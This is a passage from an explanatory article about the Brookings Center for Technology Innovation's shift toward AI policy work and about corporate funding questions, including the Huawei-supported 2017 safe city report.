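The Initiative is supposed to connect existing work. Brookings lists seven centers that the Initiative coordinates with, including the Center for Technology Innovation and others on education, Africa, regulation and China. The Initiative also does its own research, emphasizing how to test and measure AI systems, and plans a "capability hub" to help Brookings scholars use AI.

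The Center and the Initiative divide their work loosely. The Center has its own blog, podcast and AI Equity Lab, and its scholars comment on a wide range of technology policy. The Initiative is responsible for coordination and for technical work on standards. Both study how to govern AI, and Brookings' description does not rule out their covering the same question.

### The agenda in 2025 and 2026

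The Center's own description of its agenda was badly out of date by December 2025. Its "about" page at Brookings had ten areas of focus:

- digital infrastructure;
- the mobile economy;
- e-governance;
- digital media, news and entertainment;
- technology transfer;
- research and development;
- responsible innovation;
- digital medicine;
- financial inclusion;
- connected learning.

The list does not include AI. The closest item is on regulating emerging technologies, under responsible innovation, while electronic textbooks have their own item. The page gives Turner Lee as director, so someone had updated it since 2020 without revising the list to match the center's work. The list seems to date from around 2014 or 2015, since it includes mobile technology and financial inclusion.

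The Center's recent work looks very different. In early December 2026, Brookings listed ten press items on the Center's front page. Two were honors for Turner Lee, and six of the other eight were about AI or the data centers that run it. Brookings still described the Center's subject only as "technology innovation" in the one-sentence description at the top of the page.

Data centers became a major subject. Turner Lee and West wrote a report arguing for community benefit agreements, in which a developer promises money, jobs or other help to the place where it builds. In 2026 Turner Lee spoke to the New York Times about data centers' effect on rural communities, and West spoke to NPR about their possible effect on the midterm elections. This work returned the Center to infrastructure, the first item in its launch release. The Center now considers what a community gives up as well as who will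 pay.

Mark MacCarthy argued in Tech Policy Press for more legal measures in the development of AI. In November 2025, Turner Lee and Sorelle Friedler wrote an article there on the need to ban generative AI (systems that produce text or images) from schools. West had been more hopeful at the *Turning Point* event in 2020, when he said that AI could let students learn at their own pace.

The AI Equity Lab also looked beyond the United States. Brookings' *The AI Equity Lab* describes a series, "AI safety and the global majority," in which the lab gathered experts to question Western assumptions about AI safety. Turner Lee also continued to work on broadband, and in October 2025 she spoke to the radio program Marketplace Tech about the end of federal subsidies for Wi-Fi on school buses.

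The subject of jobs first drew West to AI, but none of the ten press items was about automation and employment. The Lab's areas of focus do include hiring, worker rights and the effects of AI on the workforce. Press items are a rough guide to the agenda, since they partly reflect what journalists ask about.

### Why the agenda changed

Events in AI best explain how the change began. West wrote about Amy because software had fooled his office, and about driverless cars when companies were already testing them in Pittsburgh and Mountain View. The essay introducing the Equity Lab cites false arrests and the risk of AI-generated misinformation in the 2024 election. But other think tanks saw the same events, so these events don't explain why AI became such a large part of this Center's work.

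Allen's presidency helps explain that. He co-wrote two of West's main works on AI, and West said in 2020 that Allen had "constantly pushed" them both to think about its ethical and social consequences. Brookings also started the Initiative in 2018, Allen's first full year as president, along with *A Blueprint for the Future of AI*, a series by scholars from across the institution. His influence from 2018 to 2020 is therefore well documented, but he cannot have started the work, and it continued after he left. Brookings hired Tabassi under a later president, Cecilia Rouse.

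New staff had the most influence on the work on bias. West and Allen gave bias a short section in 2018, but Turner Lee, who had joined in 2016, built a research project and later a lab around it. Other Brookings scholars were also writing about AI-related technology by 2017. Cameron Kerry and Jack Karsten, whose research West and Allen cite, counted more than $80 billion of investment in autonomous vehicles between August 2014 and June 2017.

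There is much less evidence that funders put AI at the top of the agenda. West named no funder in his 2015 paper and thanked only Schaub, for research assistance. Brookings' *2019 Annual Report* (2019) lists a Ford Foundation grant that covered AI, but the grant went to a Foreign Policy study of China. Corporate money supported a Center report on safe cities in 2017, but West had already published both automation papers by then. General donations could still have made AI an easier subject to pursue.

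## Corporate funding and the independence of the research

Technology companies have a stake in much of what the Center studies, and some of them have given money to Brookings. Whether research is independent of that money depends on four questions:

- Who chose the topic?
- Who controlled the conclusions?
- Could readers see who had paid?
- Did the donor gain from the result?

A scholar can reach her own conclusions about a topic that a company picked, and a company can profit from a report it had no part in writing. Independence also depends on the type of gift. Brookings can spend an unrestricted gift on any research, but it has to spend a restricted gift on a named project or topic. Donors who make restricted gifts therefore decide which projects get their money, even if scholars think of every project themselves.

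The Center's best-documented case of corporate funding is a report on police technology that it published in October 2017 with support from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. By then Brookings had already had to defend its corporate fundraising in public.

### The 2016 investigation

In August 2016 the New York Times published an investigation that drew on thousands of pages of internal memos and letters. Lipton and Williams (2016), in *How Think Tanks Amplify Corporate America’s Influence*, argued that think tanks were pushing their corporate donors' agendas while presenting themselves as independent. Their main examples from Brookings involved four companies:

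| Donor | Gifts | What Lipton and Williams reported |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase, a bank | $15.5 million | Memos treated a joint project on city economies partly as a way to promote the bank |
| Hitachi, a technology and industrial company | $1.8 million over a decade | Brookings reviewed its American marketing and sales strategy |
| KKR, an investment firm | $450,000 | Brookings agreed to set up meetings with community leaders in two cities where KKR was considering projects |
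| Lennar, a home builder | $400,000 | Brookings promoted its San Francisco development and made the executive in charge a nonresident senior fellow |

These examples mainly concern the Metropolitan Policy Program, whose donations grew from $4.3 million in 2005 to $12.5 million in 2013. The Center belongs to a different program, Governance Studies. According to the Brookings Institution's *2014 annual report*, each program "could be its own think tank." The four cases are therefore evidence about how one part of Brookings dealt with donors, not about the Center.

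Lipton and Williams reported that some of Lennar's money came from its solar power division, SunStreet Energy, while the Metropolitan Policy Program was publishing research on rooftop solar panels. Brookings replied that SunStreet had made one gift, $50,000 in general support for Governance Studies in January 2016, and that the scholars working on solar power had not known about it. The reply is a good answer to the charge about solar research. It also confirms that West's program took corporate money, though general support is not tied to any particular paper.

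### Brookings' reply and its rules

Talbott (2016), in *New York Times Allegations and Response*, called the overall picture "tendentious." He said Brookings did not serve a company's business interests but could share its interest in the welfare of a community. He also quoted the standard wording of Brookings' gift agreements, which lets scholars make the final decisions about a project's research agenda, content and staff, and bars them from lobbying for a donor or otherwise promoting its interests.

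Brookings disputed many details. It said, for instance, that the document it had reviewed for Hitachi was a draft paper on smart cities. But it conceded that some wording in its 2014 agreement with Lennar was inappropriate because it implied that scholars would publicly endorse the development in return for money. It also accepted that choosing a donor's project as a model had created the perception of a conflict of interest.

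Brookings had begun changing its rules before the article appeared. In 2015 it updated its vetting procedures, and a new conflicts of interest committee wrote rules for nonresident scholars. Rules for disclosing other conflicts followed in 2016. Martin Indyk, the executive vice president, told the Times that Brookings had also recently banned anonymous gifts from corporations and the foundations they back. Brookings said its policies required it to name all its donors publicly and to disclose the funding relationship when a donor took part in an event. Donors could not use Brookings events to promote their brands or products.

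These rules are strongest on disclosure and who controls the conclusions. They have less effect on the choice of topic, since a company can still decline to fund a project that doesn't interest it, and they cannot stop a donor from benefiting. The Huawei report is a useful test of the rules because Brookings had adopted them before publishing it.

### The safe city report

A "safe city" system links police cameras, sensors and communications, and Huawei sells such systems under that name. *Benefits and Best Practices of Safe City Innovation*, by Darrell West and Dan Bernstein, rated 17 cities on their use of such technology. At the time, West headed both Governance Studies and the Center, and Bernstein was a science policy fellow at another research institute.

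Cities were scored on 24 indicators worth up to five points each. The indicators form six equal groups: vision for public safety, digital infrastructure, safety record, adoption of police technology, use of data and engagement with residents. Singapore received the maximum of 120, followed by Copenhagen with 116 and London with 114. Abuja came last with 68.

Only 20 of the 120 points depend on crime or on how safe people feel. A city gets five points for having video surveillance and one for not having it, whether or not the cameras reduce crime. Kuwait City finished near the bottom with 86 points, although it scored 14 out of 20 for its safety record. New York scored 12, Paris 10 and Washington 8, but all three totaled more than 100. An index like this favors cities that buy more equipment, which suits every company that sells it, not just Huawei.

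The report also contains an arithmetic error. West and Bernstein put London's spending on public safety at $6.30 per resident, but $5.47 billion divided among 8.6 million people is about $636. Their figures for New York, Singapore and Washington are also too low by a factor of about 100. The error does not benefit Huawei, which suggests weak checking rather than bias.

### Huawei's products in the report

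Huawei's products appear in the report's case study of Lijiang, China, and Nairobi, Kenya. Police in both cities had installed wireless networks that carry video as well as voice. The report also has case studies of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Bogotá, which, unlike Lijiang and Nairobi, are among the 17 cities that West and Bernstein rated.

West and Bernstein never name Huawei in this case study. They attribute quoted passages to "a research report" and to "analysts," but both links on the page lead to a Huawei brochure, "eLTE Success Stories." They repeat an estimate from the local Chinese police that accidents fell by 50 percent and emergency response became 30 percent more efficient. They give no starting figures or outside data that would let a reader check the estimate.

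West and Bernstein also seem to have the wrong city. They place the network in Lijiang, the city in Yunnan province with a famous old town, but describe police patrols along 83 kilometers of the Li River. That river is in Guangxi, roughly 1,000 kilometers to the east, and its Chinese name is also spelled "Lijiang" in the Latin alphabet. A call to the police force would have cleared this up, so they probably relied on the brochure without checking it.

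The account of Nairobi also needs caution. West and Bernstein wrote that the network had made the police more efficient and emergency responses more effective. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, later compared Huawei's claims about Kenya with police data. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46 percent in 2015 in the areas its systems covered, but the police recorded a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the installation. West and Bernstein did not use the 46 percent figure, but their evidence did come from Huawei.

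West and Bernstein's table of companies that supply public safety technology has 23 entries, including Cisco, Hitachi and NEC, but not Huawei, their donor. This may be because the table covers only the rated cities. West and Bernstein thus publicized several other companies more openly than Huawei. But a reader of the case study could not tell that Huawei had supplied the systems they praised in it.

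Huawei is also a source for the report's economic argument. Three of the eight rows in a table of benefits come from a Huawei study, which found that countries with better digital connectivity had higher productivity, innovation and competitiveness. West and Bernstein credit Huawei in the text but not in the table. They call these correlations "impressive technology benefits," though the reason for them may be that richer countries can afford better networks.

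Some of their advice fits Huawei's business closely. They urged cities to spend more on digital infrastructure and to build command centers that use broadband trunking, the type of network used in the Lijiang and Nairobi cases. They also wrote that governments want suppliers with a record of success elsewhere and the capacity to serve millions of residents, a preference that favors large companies.

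Other parts are less favorable to a surveillance company. West and Bernstein noted that most cities use local firms, and they described privacy problems in New York, Saudi Arabia and Colombia. But they raised no privacy concerns about China, even though they praised a Chinese police network and reported 470,000 cameras in Beijing.

It is less clear who chose the topic. If Huawei signed the standard gift agreement, West and Bernstein had the final say over the subject and the content, and the subject suited West's long interest in government technology. But they used two examples from outside their own sample, and both came from Huawei's brochure. This suggests Huawei influenced the material, either by proposing the examples or just by making them easy to find.

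### Disclosure and publicity

Brookings disclosed Huawei's support in the opening pages of the report, without giving an amount. The web page for *Benefits and best practices of safe city innovation* has only a note at the bottom mentioning "a diverse array of funders." The same note appears under *Ranking global cities on public safety innovation*, a Brookings post in which West summarized the findings and again recommended broadband trunking. The note looks like a standard footer and not an attempt to hide Huawei's support, but people who read only the web pages would not learn of that support.

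Huawei publicized the report at its Asia Pacific Innovation Day in Kuala Lumpur on November 9, 2017. Huawei's press release, *Brookings Institution releases report ranking global cities on public safety innovation* (2017), quoted West on the need for cities to overcome obstacles such as poor funding and privacy concerns. Amy Lin, a senior vice president at Huawei, hoped the report would "strongly urge" governments to invest in public safety, and said Huawei was ready to provide "tailor-made solutions." The release does not mention that Huawei had supported the report.

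The location was well chosen, because West and Bernstein had placed Kuala Lumpur among the cities slow to adopt police technology. Asia was also Huawei's largest market for these systems. CSIS later counted 73 safe city agreements worldwide, 37 percent of them with Asian countries.

Brookings banned product promotion at its own events, but the ban did not obviously cover an event held by a donor. Talbott's distinction between business and community interests doesn't help much here either, since Huawei sold the systems that West and Bernstein recommended for the good of cities. In its 2016 reply, Brookings had quoted two of its own scholars warning that, to a private company, "a smart city is often whatever that firm happens to be selling." West and Bernstein's work would have benefited from some of that skepticism. Huawei gained publicity from their work, but that does not show that it gained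 sales.

### The dispute over Huawei's money

Criticism of the report grew in late 2018, when American prosecutors were pursuing Huawei and its chief financial officer. The journalist Isaac Stone Fish wrote a column in the Washington Post about Huawei's ties to Brookings. Lo wrote in his South China Morning Post column *US hack leads the charge against China* that Stone Fish accused Brookings of being in Huawei's pay and of praising technology that Chinese security forces used.

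Lo dismissed this as guilt by association. He wrote that the cameras monitored a river popular with tourists to prevent drownings and illegal dumping. That is a reasonable objection to treating a river patrol as political repression. But West and Bernstein had presented the system as a tool for fighting crime and did not mention drownings. Lo also did not address the pair's use of the donor's marketing material.

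In January 2019 Yoichi Funabashi wrote in Project Syndicate that Brookings was "under scrutiny" for six-figure donations from Huawei, which many people considered a security threat. The figure covers Huawei's gifts to Brookings as a whole, so it does not show how much the safe city report cost. Funabashi was writing about the difficulties of think tanks in general, and in The Japan Times version he also discussed competition from for-profit research firms, tension between the United States and China, and public distrust of experts.

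The security concern is separate from the question of independence, because an American company's brochure would have been just as weak a basis for the case study.

The Peterson Institute for International Economics, another think tank that had taken Huawei's money, said it had ended its relationship with the company in 2018, according to *Huawei-Funded Think Tank Takes Aim at Top China Hawk*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon. Brookings continued to publish research on Huawei, and in April 2021 it held an online event, *Examining China's telecommunications ambitions*, to discuss two new reports, one of them titled "Huawei meets history." The event does not show whether Huawei was still a donor to Brookings.

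### Microsoft

The 2016 investigation also linked to a signed October 2013 agreement between Brookings and Microsoft. Neither Lipton and Williams nor Talbott identified the program it concerned, so it cannot be counted as a gift to the Center. Brookings said that its outside auditors had examined the Microsoft relationship and were confident that its tax return was fair, but this did not address whether Microsoft had influenced its research.

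West had contact with Microsoft before the Center opened. Microsoft's *Media Advisory* (2010) announced that Brad Smith, the company's general counsel, would give the main speech at a Brookings forum on cloud computing that January and then join a panel moderated by West. Less than three months later, West published his estimate of cloud savings. The paper used Microsoft case studies, and Microsoft then publicized it. Microsoft benefited from the paper, but this does not show that the company paid for it.

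Phone makers also had reason to welcome West's optimistic papers on the mobile economy, and AI companies could like his and Allen's advice against regulating specific algorithms. These shared interests are a good reason to look for a funding note, but they are not evidence that a donor chose the subject or shaped the argument.
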